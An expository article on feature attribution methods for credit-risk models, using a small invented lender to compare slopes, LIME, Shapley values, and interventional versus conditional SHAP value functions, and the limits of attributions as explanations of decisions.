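# Whether feature attributions explain the model, the decision or the world

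## Risk scores, refusals and what a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to a particular output. Data scientists compute these lists for models too large to read directly, such as neural networks or the big ensembles of decision trees that some lenders use to estimate credit risk. A US lender that turns an applicant down must give its "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how the use of opaque models in lending led to proposals to draft the notices containing these reasons with explanation algorithms.

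A model's features are its inputs, such as income or credit utilization, the share of available credit that a person is using. The model uses them to compute a score, here an estimate of the probability p that the person will default. Many credit models work in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because separate contributions add up on that scale. When a default probability rises from 10 to 20 percent, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the log odds rise by ln 2.25, or 0.81 (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*).

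The lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold and refusing everyone who scores above it. Most attributions need a reference, which is the record or group of records that the applicant's score is compared with. For example, a credit utilization of 60 percent counts against an applicant only when compared with people who use less of their credit.

### One refusal, three questions

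Take an invented lender with a deliberately small model:

score (log odds of default) = −2.4 + 0.5 × missed payments + 1.0 × utilization − 0.02 × years of credit history

An applicant with average values scores −2.2, which means a default risk of about 10 percent. The lender refuses anyone who scores above −1.45, a risk of about 19 percent. It therefore turns down a woman who scores −1.4, a risk of just under 20 percent.

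| Feature | Weight | Average | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past year | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.40 |
| Credit utilization | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Years of credit history | −0.02 | 10 | 5 | +0.10 |

The table shows how the model reached her score. Her score is 0.80 above the average, and the missed payment accounts for half of that difference.

The lender refused her because her risk score was over the threshold, but only by 0.05. An average value on any one of the three features would have got her the loan, so her short credit history, which accounts for an eighth of the gap, was as decisive as the missed payment. The contributions alone do not show this. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a credit denial in which income and loan amount carry the largest weights. The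 weights do not show whether changing one of them would be enough to reverse the denial, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fail. The refusal also depends on things outside the risk model, since a lender may accept a fairly high default risk if the interest rate is high enough.

Suppose the applicant lost her job in the spring, lived on her credit card and missed a payment in June. The model has no feature for employment, though losing her wage led to both the balance and the missed payment and is the most likely reason she would fail to repay. If an aunt paid off the card, the applicant's score would drop to −2.0, well within the limit, and she would still be out of work. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the system can learn what caused its decision by changing an input and watching the output, but this need not reveal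 anything about causes outside the system.

Risk also differs from outcome. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes three things: whether a person would repay, what decision her true probability of repaying would warrant under the lender's threshold, and what the lender actually decides from an estimated probability and possibly faulty data. A young person with a high salary and low credit utilization is a good risk but may still default after an accident. Likewise, a lender can apply its own rule correctly and refuse someone who would have repaid.

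Writers on feature attribution often move from claims about the model to claims about the world without saying so. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) complain that research conflates auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon behind the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) pose the choice in their title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* In the glossary of Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues' *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), "explanation", as the field uses the word, concerns how a model works, not how the world works. The two can easily differ in credit. Sudjianto and Burakov observe that once a lender has a person's payment history and credit inquiries, utilization may add little further information about default, even where it accounts for a substantial part of the model's score.

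### Slopes and local stand-ins

The simplest kind of attribution is a slope. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. They started from a linear score, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Near any given image, a linear formula approximates a deep network, and its weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel moves the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, and a saliency map displays them as a picture.

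For the invented lender, the method returns the weights: 1.0 for utilization, 0.5 for a missed payment and −0.02 for a year of history. Every applicant gets the same three numbers, whatever their record. Utilization ranks first, whereas the table ranked missed payments first. Measuring utilization in percentage points changes its slope to 0.01, which puts it last. A slope therefore measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a feature, in whatever units the modeller chose. Slopes do not generally add up to the score or to the difference between two scores.

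LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates a model f near one record with a simple linear formula g. It uses only the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies z of the record, runs f on each, and gives each copy a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then fits g, limited to a handful of features, to minimize the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))². The coefficients of g are the attribution.

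In one test of LIME, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME traced a prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The attribution was a correct and useful account of the model, but it was not a finding about atheists.

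Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the record, no linear formula may describe it faithfully. The fitted formula also may not reproduce the score it is meant to explain. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME on 160 tasks with an optimizer whose weights had to match the prediction. LIME described the neighbourhood less accurately than the optimizer in 56 of them. LIME's largest advantages came where its weights missed the prediction by about 1.0 or more, so an applicant given those weights would see an explanation of a different score from the one she received.

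### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture when the amount each partner adds depends on who else has joined. Each partner receives the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the partners could join one at a time. For a prediction, the features take the place of the partners and the model's output takes the place of the proceeds.

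The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the output when only the features in a set S are known, measured from the output when none are, so that v(∅) = 0. With N the set of all n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what i adds to the features already in S. The fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

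Suppose a different model, in which two features interact, scores an applicant 0.4 above the reference for a late payment alone, 0.2 above for high utilization alone, and 1.2 above for both together. If the late payment enters first, it adds 0.4 and utilization then adds 0.8. If utilization enters first, it adds 0.2 and the late payment then adds 1.0. Averaged over the two orders, the late payment contributes (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7 and utilization contributes (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, which add up to the full 1.2.

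*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the logical expression "1 OR 1" to show why Shapley values average over all the orders in which features can be revealed. General explanation methods of the time hid one feature at a time. Hiding either 1 leaves the result at 1, so both come out as irrelevant, which is absurd. Shapley's averaging avoids this. With both values hidden and all combinations equally likely, the expected result is 3/4. Knowing either value raises it to 1, and each value gets half of the increase, or 1/8. A lender that refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or a court judgment is applying the same kind of rule, and hiding one feature at a time would give an applicant with both no reason for her refusal.

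Four axioms single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: Σφᵢ = v(N). The contributions add up to the whole difference between the applicant's output and the reference output.
- Symmetry: if v(S∪{i}) = v(S∪{j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ. Features that always add the same amount get the same number.
- Null player (also "dummy"): if v(S∪{i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0. A feature that never adds anything gets nothing.
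- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w). If an output is the sum of two parts, the contributions to the parts add up to the contribution to the whole.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch why in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. Any value function is a weighted sum of games that each produce value only when every member of a fixed group is present. In such a game, the null-player axiom gives players outside the group zero, while symmetry and efficiency divide the value equally among the members. By additivity, each player's total is the sum of its shares in the weighted games. In the example above, 0.4 belongs to the late payment, 0.2 belongs to utilization, and the remaining 0.6 arises only when both are present. Each gets half of that 0.6, so the totals are again 0.7 and 0.5.

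Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to individual predictions. They estimated the values by sampling orders of the features, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. The approach became popular through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that LIME, the earlier Shapley methods and several techniques for neural networks all produce a starting value plus one number per feature. They showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions: they add up to the score along with the starting value, they give zero to missing features, and they never shrink a feature's number when the model changes so that the feature counts for more. They also found the weights under which a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values.

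For a linear model with independent features the averaging drops out. An unknown feature enters the expected score at its average μᵢ, so learning its value xᵢ changes the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), whichever other features are already known. Every order gives the same amount, and

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

This is the last column of the lender's table. Lundberg and Lee mistakenly print the formula with the model's intercept (−2.4 in the example) as the starting value. The sum is correct only if it starts from the average score (−2.2). When features are correlated, the result depends on how one fills in the unknown features. Interventional attributions ignore the known features when filling in the unknown ones, and the formula still holds. Conditional attributions use values typical of people who share the known features, and generally differ from what the formula gives.

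In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear rule with four independent features. By the formula above, the average size of a contribution is 37.5 points for credit inquiries, 31.25 for length of history, 25 for utilization and 24 for delinquencies. Li then trained five kinds of model on the data, all with low error, and computed SHAP values for each. Inquiries received between 35.6 and 41.8 points, depending on the model, and a support vector machine ranked delinquencies slightly above utilization, reversing their true order. The discrepancies are mostly small, and SHAP's own approximations may account for some of them. Still, this was about as easy a case as credit data could offer, and the SHAP values for the same rule differed across all five models.

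### Which total, and compared with whom

The axioms determine how to divide a total once the user has chosen v, and that choice includes the scale. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted LIME to probabilities. It can also be fitted to log odds, but as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, the coefficients then represent changes in log odds, which are further removed from the final decision. Averages also can't be converted directly from one scale to the other. Sudjianto and Burakov consider a score that is equally likely to be 0 or 4 in log odds. Its average is 2, but the log odds of the average probability are 1.05.

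The total to be divided could also be the refusal itself, counted as 1, with acceptance as 0. For the woman in the example, the score has to rise by 0.75 from the average record to reach the threshold, and her two largest contributions add up to only 0.70. She is refused only when all three features are included, so by symmetry each gets one third of the refusal. When the score gap is divided instead, her missed payment gets half and her short history gets an eighth. Shanklin and colleagues observe that evaluations of explanations use only the model's score, even when the output to be explained is a decision. For this applicant, such an evaluation would favour the unequal shares.

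The reference matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets 1/2 when measured from (0, 0), but from (1, 0) the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The refused woman's attributions also change if she is compared with a successful applicant who missed one payment too but has average utilization and an average length of history. That applicant scores −1.8, and of the 0.40 difference between them, utilization accounts for 0.30 and length of history for 0.10. The missed payment gets nothing, although it ranked first in the comparison with the average applicant. A notice that named it as the main reason and a notice that left it out could both rest on correctly computed Shapley values.

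## What it means to leave a feature out

The Shapley formula uses the model's output when only some of the features are known, but a credit model has no such output. The invented lender's model cannot compute a score unless missed payments, utilization and years of history all have values. Whoever computes a Shapley value therefore has to decide how to fill in the missing features, and the value function v(S) expresses that decision as a formula.

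One way to leave features out is to train a new model without them. With ten features, this requires 1,024 models, one for each possible set, and the attribution describes all of those models together rather than the one that scored the applicant. The common methods keep the original model and replace the missing features with values from other people's data.

### Three ways to fill the blank

Let x be the applicant's record, S the set of known features and S̄ the set of missing ones. The simplest value function takes the missing values from a fixed reference record r:

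$$v_{\text{ref}}(S)=f(x_S,\;r_{\bar S})$$

This is the model's score for a made-up record with the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference's values for all the others. It is what the model would output if the applicant differed from the reference only in the features in S.

The interventional value function replaces the single reference with X, a person drawn at random from some population:

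$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\;X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

This method calculates the model's average output if the applicant kept these feature values and took all the others from random people.

The conditional value function makes up no records. It averages the scores of people who share the applicant's known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional formula gives the model's average output for people who match the applicant on the features in S. In all three formulas, v(∅) is the reference score or the average score. Subtracting it from every v(S) sets v(∅) to 0 without changing the attributions. Many papers call the interventional formula "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the conditional formula "observational" or "on-manifold".

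Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat the interventional attribution as an average of fixed-reference attributions, with the reference drawn at random. The result depends on the population it is drawn from, such as all applicants or only the accepted ones. It also depends on whether the missing values all come from the same random person. In their example, two yes/no features always agree, with half the population at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), and the model is f = x₁·x₂. The average score is 1/2 if both values come from the same person, but 1/4 if each is drawn from a different person. Someone at (1, 1) scores 1, so the total to be divided between the features is 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

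When features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, so the interventional and conditional averages are equal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, which is hard to compute, and then substituted the interventional one by assuming that features are independent. Credit data violate that assumption because older people tend to have longer credit histories, and people with large card balances tend to have high utilization. For such data, the published definition and the program that came with it give different numbers.

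### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, so f = x₁. The features could be card utilization and card balance, each standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and they are jointly normal with correlation 0.8. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has x₁ = x₂ = 2 and a score of 2.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
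|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two columns differ only in the cell where x₂ alone is known. For that cell, the interventional method draws x₁ from the whole population, where its average is 0, while the conditional method draws x₁ from people with x₂ = 2, where its average is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

Under the interventional value function, x₁ adds 2 whether it enters first or second, so the attributions are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under the conditional value function, x₁ adds 2 if it enters first but only 0.4 if it enters after x₂, an average of 1.2. x₂, which the model does not use, adds 1.6 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, an average of 0.8. It therefore receives 40 percent of the credit for the score, and this share approaches half as the correlation between the features approaches 1.

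This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never adds anything to v, because x₂ does add something in the conditional column. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that users care about a different property, which is that a feature f never uses should get zero. They fitted a linear model of disease progression to records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitting procedure dropped seven of the ten features, but conditional attributions still gave credit to the dropped features. Chen and colleagues found the same in a model of five-year mortality fitted to survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which was not an input to the model, to the list of features to be explained, it received credit and the shares of the other features shrank.

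An attribution can also have the wrong sign. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples has the model f = 100x + y and three equally common kinds of people: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Here x could stand for a bankruptcy, y for a recent credit inquiry and f for a risk score. Both features can only raise the score. Yet a person with both gets an attribution of about −7.9 for the inquiry, and a person with a bankruptcy and no inquiry gets about +16.1 for having no inquiry. Everyone without an inquiry in this population has a bankruptcy, so the absence of an inquiry predicts a high score. A lender that copied these numbers into a notice would tell the second person that her lack of inquiries counted against her, even though it lowered her score by one point.

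### Scores for people who could not exist

Interventional attributions avoid all of this, but they can depend on the model's scores for impossible applicants. To find out how much being 22 contributes to a young applicant's score, the method keeps her age and replaces the length of her credit history with those of randomly chosen people. Some of them have been borrowing for 30 years, so the average includes the model's score for a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history.

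A small case shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are 22 with 2 years of history and half are 60 with 30 years. Model A ignores age and scores everyone at −0.02 × years of history. Model B does the same but adds 1.0 if the history is longer than the time since the applicant turned 18. No applicant meets that condition, so the models give every applicant the same score. The younger applicants score −0.04, which is 0.28 above the average of −0.32. The Shapley values divide that 0.28 as follows:

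| | Interventional: age | Interventional: history | Conditional: age | Conditional: history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Model B | +0.25 | +0.03 | +0.14 | +0.14 |

Under model B, the interventional method attributes nearly all of the difference to age because of a penalty that has never applied to anyone. The conditional method must give both models the same explanation because it uses only the scores of real applicants. But it also attributes half of the difference to age under model A, which doesn't use age.

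Few lenders would write such a rule by hand, but a flexible model can behave just as oddly where it has no training data, and its accuracy would not reveal this. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show how engineered features lead to this problem. If a data set contains x₁, x₂ and their product x₃ = x₁·x₂, then fixing x₁ and x₂ while drawing x₃ at random almost always produces an impossible record. The same happens in credit files, where utilization is the balance divided by the limit. An interventional average will include people who owe $9,000 on a $10,000 limit and have a utilization of 5 percent.

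Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared interventional and conditional attributions on synthetic records with 20 features. In 99 percent of the records, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1 percent, the first five features followed the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. Since those five features were known to make a record an outlier, Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless they received the five largest attributions. Interventional attributions were wrong a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds of the time with the most. Conditional attributions had a far lower error rate. The interventional method mixes values from two records, which often creates a record whose features disagree, so it was comparing the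 outliers with outliers it had created. However, the test suits the conditional method, because these records are unusual in that they break a correlation.

### The case for each side

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional average with a distinction between a person's true features and the inputs of a program. An applicant's age is a fact about her. The number in the age field is something a clerk can overwrite without making her any older. Whatever the causal relations between age, income and debt in the world, the inputs cause the output, and a question about the model is a question about that step alone. To find the effect of setting some inputs, one holds them fixed and lets the others vary as they do in the population. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, where do(·) marks a value that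 someone has set rather than observed, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,\;X_{\bar S})]$$

where Y is the model's output and not the borrower's later behaviour. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software was right and their definition was wrong. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

They had in mind Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), whose *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* does exactly that. Aas and colleagues start from the conditional definition and treat the independence assumption in Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression-based program, as an error to be removed. If the features are jointly normal, a linear regression on the known features gives the average of each missing one. When only feature i is known, a missing feature j has the average

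$$\mu_j+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_i}\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two features, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations. In the example above this comes to 0.8 × 2. For data far from normal, they weight each training record by how closely it matches the applicant on the known features. That works when few features are known. With many known features hardly anyone matches, so their best method switches to assuming normality once more than three are known.

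Each paper reports experiments in its favour, but they support it less than they seem to because they assume its preferred attributions are correct. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the interventional answer, as the correct attribution, so conditional values could not have done better. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional values as the truth. In a ten-feature simulation with skewed data, Kernel SHAP's estimates were off by 1.182 on average, and those of the best new method by 0.199. This shows that one can estimate conditional values fairly well in ten dimensions, but not that an applicant should get those values.

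Aas and colleagues showed that the choice has large effects on real lending data. They trained a model of mortgage default on 12,696 customers, using 28 features that summarized a year of balances and transactions. For features nearly independent of the others, such as the variability of transfers into the checking account, the conditional method and Kernel SHAP agreed closely. For the highest checking balance, which is strongly related to many other features, they gave very different values. The researchers then added up the attributions within groups of correlated features. For one customer, the same group raised the default probability most under the conditional method and lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

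Frye and colleagues argue that interventional attributions can conceal a model's reliance on information about sex. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of people. Its interventional attribution for sex was zero, but the conditional attributions were similar for both networks, presumably because the altered network had learned to recover much of the same information from other features. Kumar and colleagues cite related work in which a model discriminates against real people but not on the artificial records that Kernel SHAP generates.

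Sundararajan and Najmi describe nearly the same situation and draw the opposite lesson. Suppose a model does not use a feature, as fairness requires. A conditional attribution may still give that feature a sizable number and lead an auditor to believe that the model is sensitive to it. Both sides are right about the arithmetic. If men and women differ in average utilization, a model that uses only utilization will have a nonzero conditional attribution for sex, whether or not anyone designed utilization as a substitute. The interventional attribution is zero because overwriting the sex field does not change the score, while the conditional attribution is nonzero because knowing a person's sex helps to predict it. An auditor needs to know both facts, but the second does not require Shapley values, since anyone with the scores can compute v({sex}), the average score of people of that sex.

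Conditional attributions are also fragile when they rely on exact matching. If every feature value in an applicant's file is unique in the data, as an income recorded to the cent may be, whichever feature enters first identifies her completely and is credited with the whole difference between her score and the average. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, averaged over all orders, every feature then gets an equal share whatever the model does. Counting near matches as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on the tolerance. In the diabetes data, they changed when the tolerance went from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed reference, which they prove is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms stated for f itself, though they acknowledge that it is likely to produce unrealistic inputs.

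Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional values a "catch-22". Interventional values depend on how the model extrapolates to records unlike any it was trained on. Conditional values require a second statistical model of how the features are related, which the lender's model does not contain and which may itself be wrong. Conditional values also depend on which inputs are counted. In the earlier example, a late payment alone added 0.4, high utilization alone added 0.2 and both together added 1.2, which gave Shapley values of 0.7 for the late payment and 0.5 for utilization. If the lender adds a second utilization figure, from another credit bureau, that always equals the first, every score stays the same. But by Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the late payment now gets 0.8 and each utilization figure gets 0.2, so the total for utilization falls from 0.5 to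 0.4. Treating the two figures as a single feature would restore the original values, but someone has to decide to do so.

### Does it depend on the application?

Chen and colleagues proposed choosing between the interventional and conditional averages according to the purpose of the explanation. When someone wants to know about a particular model, attributions should be "true to the model" and use the interventional average. When the model is only a means of studying something else, attributions should be "true to the data" and use the conditional average. They gave one example of each.

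The credit case used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, once with each value function. They then simulated applicants replacing up to ten features, in ranked order, with the average value. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. Chen and colleagues note that this makes sense given the formula. In a linear model, the interventional value wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the score changes when feature i is set to its average. No other ranking could have lowered the log odds further at any step, so the experiment illustrates a definition rather than testing it. It is also little guide to what real applicants could do, since nobody can set the age of their oldest account to the average.

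The biology case used real activity measurements for 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, defined a simulated drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, and trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero. They then ranked the genes by average attribution. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional one. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. If it drops a true gene, the interventional attribution for that gene is zero, but the conditional attribution still gives it some credit because of the correlation. For the same reason, the conditional attribution also credits correlated genes that had no effect on the response, which a biologist choosing which genes to test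 next may find acceptable.

A second run of the biology case weakens the conclusion. Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Interventional attributions for this model recovered about as many true genes as conditional attributions had for the Lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. Changing the model made the conditional value function unnecessary, even though the aim was to learn about the data.

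The phrase "true to the data" is also too strong. The conditional formula contains the model f and the distribution of the features X, but not the outcome. In the example with f = x₁, the unused feature gets 0.8 whether or not either feature is related to default. Frye and colleagues show that if the model's output equals the true probability of default given all the features, then v(S) equals the true probability given the features in S, and the attributions describe which features are predictive. They checked this on survey data, with a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. Conditional attributions for this one forest agreed with the values they got by training a separate forest on each of the 1,024 sets of features. A lender can't assume that its own model is that accurate. And a feature that predicts default doesn't necessarily cause it, which is why *Causal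 Shapley Values* (2020) replaces both averages with one that follows causal relations among the features.

Assigning credit to features can serve different purposes. A refused applicant may want to know which entries in her file raised her score, while an examiner looking at the same refusal may want to know whether scores differ by sex. Both questions concern the same model and the same decision, but the interventional average suits the applicant's question and the conditional average is closer to the examiner's. The choice of average depends on the question, and once the question is stated precisely, there is little left to dispute about which average fits it.

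An applicant who receives interventional attributions from model B learns that age accounts for 0.25 of her 0.28. This is true to the model, because the program would penalize a 22-year-old with a 30-year history. But it still poorly explains why her score differs from those of the other applicants, none of whom ever triggered the penalty. Chen and colleagues hope for models rebuilt on independent underlying factors, for which the two averages would agree.

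### Staying close to real records

Some later work tries to keep the interventional question while avoiding impossible people. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) marks out a region Z of plausible records and averages only over the mixed records that fall inside it:

$$v_{\mathcal Z}(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\cdot \mathbf{1}\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in \mathcal Z\}\bigr]}{\Pr\bigl[(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in \mathcal Z\bigr]}$$

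1{·} equals 1 for records inside Z and 0 for records outside it, so the model's behaviour on implausible records has no effect. The paper proves that its value function is the closest to the interventional one among value functions with this kind of robustness.

The two age models show the drawback of this compromise. Let Z exclude the 22-year-old with 30 years of history and allow the 60-year-old with 2 years, who might be a recent immigrant. Age 22 can then occur only with 2 years of history, so knowing the applicant's age reveals her history, and both features get 0.14 under both models. Model B's phantom penalty no longer affects the attribution, but age again gets half the credit under model A, which ignores it. Whenever some combinations are impossible, excluding them makes one feature informative about another, which is how unused features get credit. The user also has to choose the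 boundary of Z, and if it is wide enough, the method gives the ordinary interventional average again.

A conditional average is a projection of f onto the functions that use only the known features, and it gives the closest such function in squared error. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) reports recent work that projects onto the same sets of functions at a different angle, which accounts for the dependence between features. The paper presents this as a principled basis for choosing a value function, which earlier comparisons lacked.

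Other researchers have made conditional values easier to obtain. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that computes them in R and Python. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with neural networks pretrained on many tables. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) adds confidence intervals for a feature's average importance across a population. In simulations with 500 records, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value between 91 and 96 percent of the time. The five simulated features were independent, so the choice of value function made no difference. The intervals also do not apply to one applicant's attributions.

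Researchers still have not agreed on a standard. The tabular foundation model paper calls conditional values the standard in the field. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), from the same month, calls the interventional perspective dominant in recent research and in the most widely used software. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also calls the interventional value function the most common. Gnasso, who works on conditional values, writes that the choice is "not a settled matter" and that the two methods estimate different quantities.

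TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, has two settings. One is interventional, and the other uses the proportions of training records that went down each branch. TreeSHAP's developers presented that second setting as a way to account for dependence, but in the skewed-data simulation by Aas and colleagues its error against the conditional values was 1.181, nearly the same as Kernel SHAP's 1.182. According to Gnasso, recent releases default to the interventional setting. Two lenders that both report "SHAP values" for the same model may therefore report different quantities, and a single lender's values may change in meaning after a software update. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state the value function in every study that uses attributions.

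*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including fixed-reference, interventional and conditional ones. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews using data on credit, fraud, income and maternal health. The screen layout stayed the same, so only the numbers and the reasons derived from them changed, and some reviews included no attribution. No version made participants' decisions more accurate than having no attribution, but attributions did make participants more confident. The participants were judging whether a case was risky, not whether the attribution described the model correctly, so the result doesn't favour any value function. It does suggest that people who rely on attributions could fail to notice a poorly chosen value function.

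## What an attribution tells about the model's behaviour

Even after a lender has settled on a value function and a reference, the sign of an attribution does not reliably show how the model behaves close to the applicant's own record. In the invented lender's linear model, an applicant with a utilization of 10 percent, 20 points below average, gets an attribution of −0.20 for it. Lower utilization would reduce her risk score further, so the negative attribution does not mean that paying down her card would raise her risk. Because the model is linear, she can still recover the slope by dividing the attribution by her distance from the average (−0.20/−0.20 = 1.0), but this does not work with a curved model.

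### A positive number on a falling curve

Suppose a model has a single feature, utilization u, and estimates risk as u(1 − u). The reference is someone with u = 0, whose estimated risk is 0. The applicant has u = 0.9 and an estimated risk of 0.09. Because u is the only feature, its attribution is the whole difference, +0.09.

Suppose she pays off some of her balance, lowering her utilization u from 0.9 to 0.8. Her risk rises from 0.09 to 0.16. It peaks at 0.25 when u = 0.5 and drops below 0.09 only once u is under 0.1. The slope at her starting point is 1 − 2u = −0.8, which has the opposite sign from the attribution.

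The calculation is correct. The attribution compares two records, one at 0.9 and one at 0, and doesn't use the values in between. Dividing 0.09 by 0.9 gives 0.1, the average slope between them. Integrated gradients, a method often used on neural networks, averages the slopes along the straight line from the reference to the applicant and multiplies the result by the distance, which here also gives 0.09.

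It is also a mistake to read an attribution of zero as meaning that changing the feature would have no effect. An applicant at u = 1 has a risk of 0, the same as the reference, so her attribution is 0, but lowering her utilization to 0.9 would raise her risk to 0.09. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found this mistake in a study of cancer trials. The study's researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

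### The impossibility theorem

The curve could be an unlucky example. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Three models of the same applicant, all measured from u = 0, show the idea:

| Model | Attribution at u = 0.9 | Risk at 0.9 | Risk at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: u(1 − u) | +0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B: 0.1u | +0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| C: 0.25 up to u = 0.5, then u(1 − u) | −0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

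A and B have the same attribution, but paying down the card raises the risk under A and lowers it under B. A and C behave identically for everyone with a utilization above 50 percent, but their attributions have opposite signs.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the average reference output, which is the efficiency axiom. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature in an additive model (a sum of separate functions, one per feature) gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

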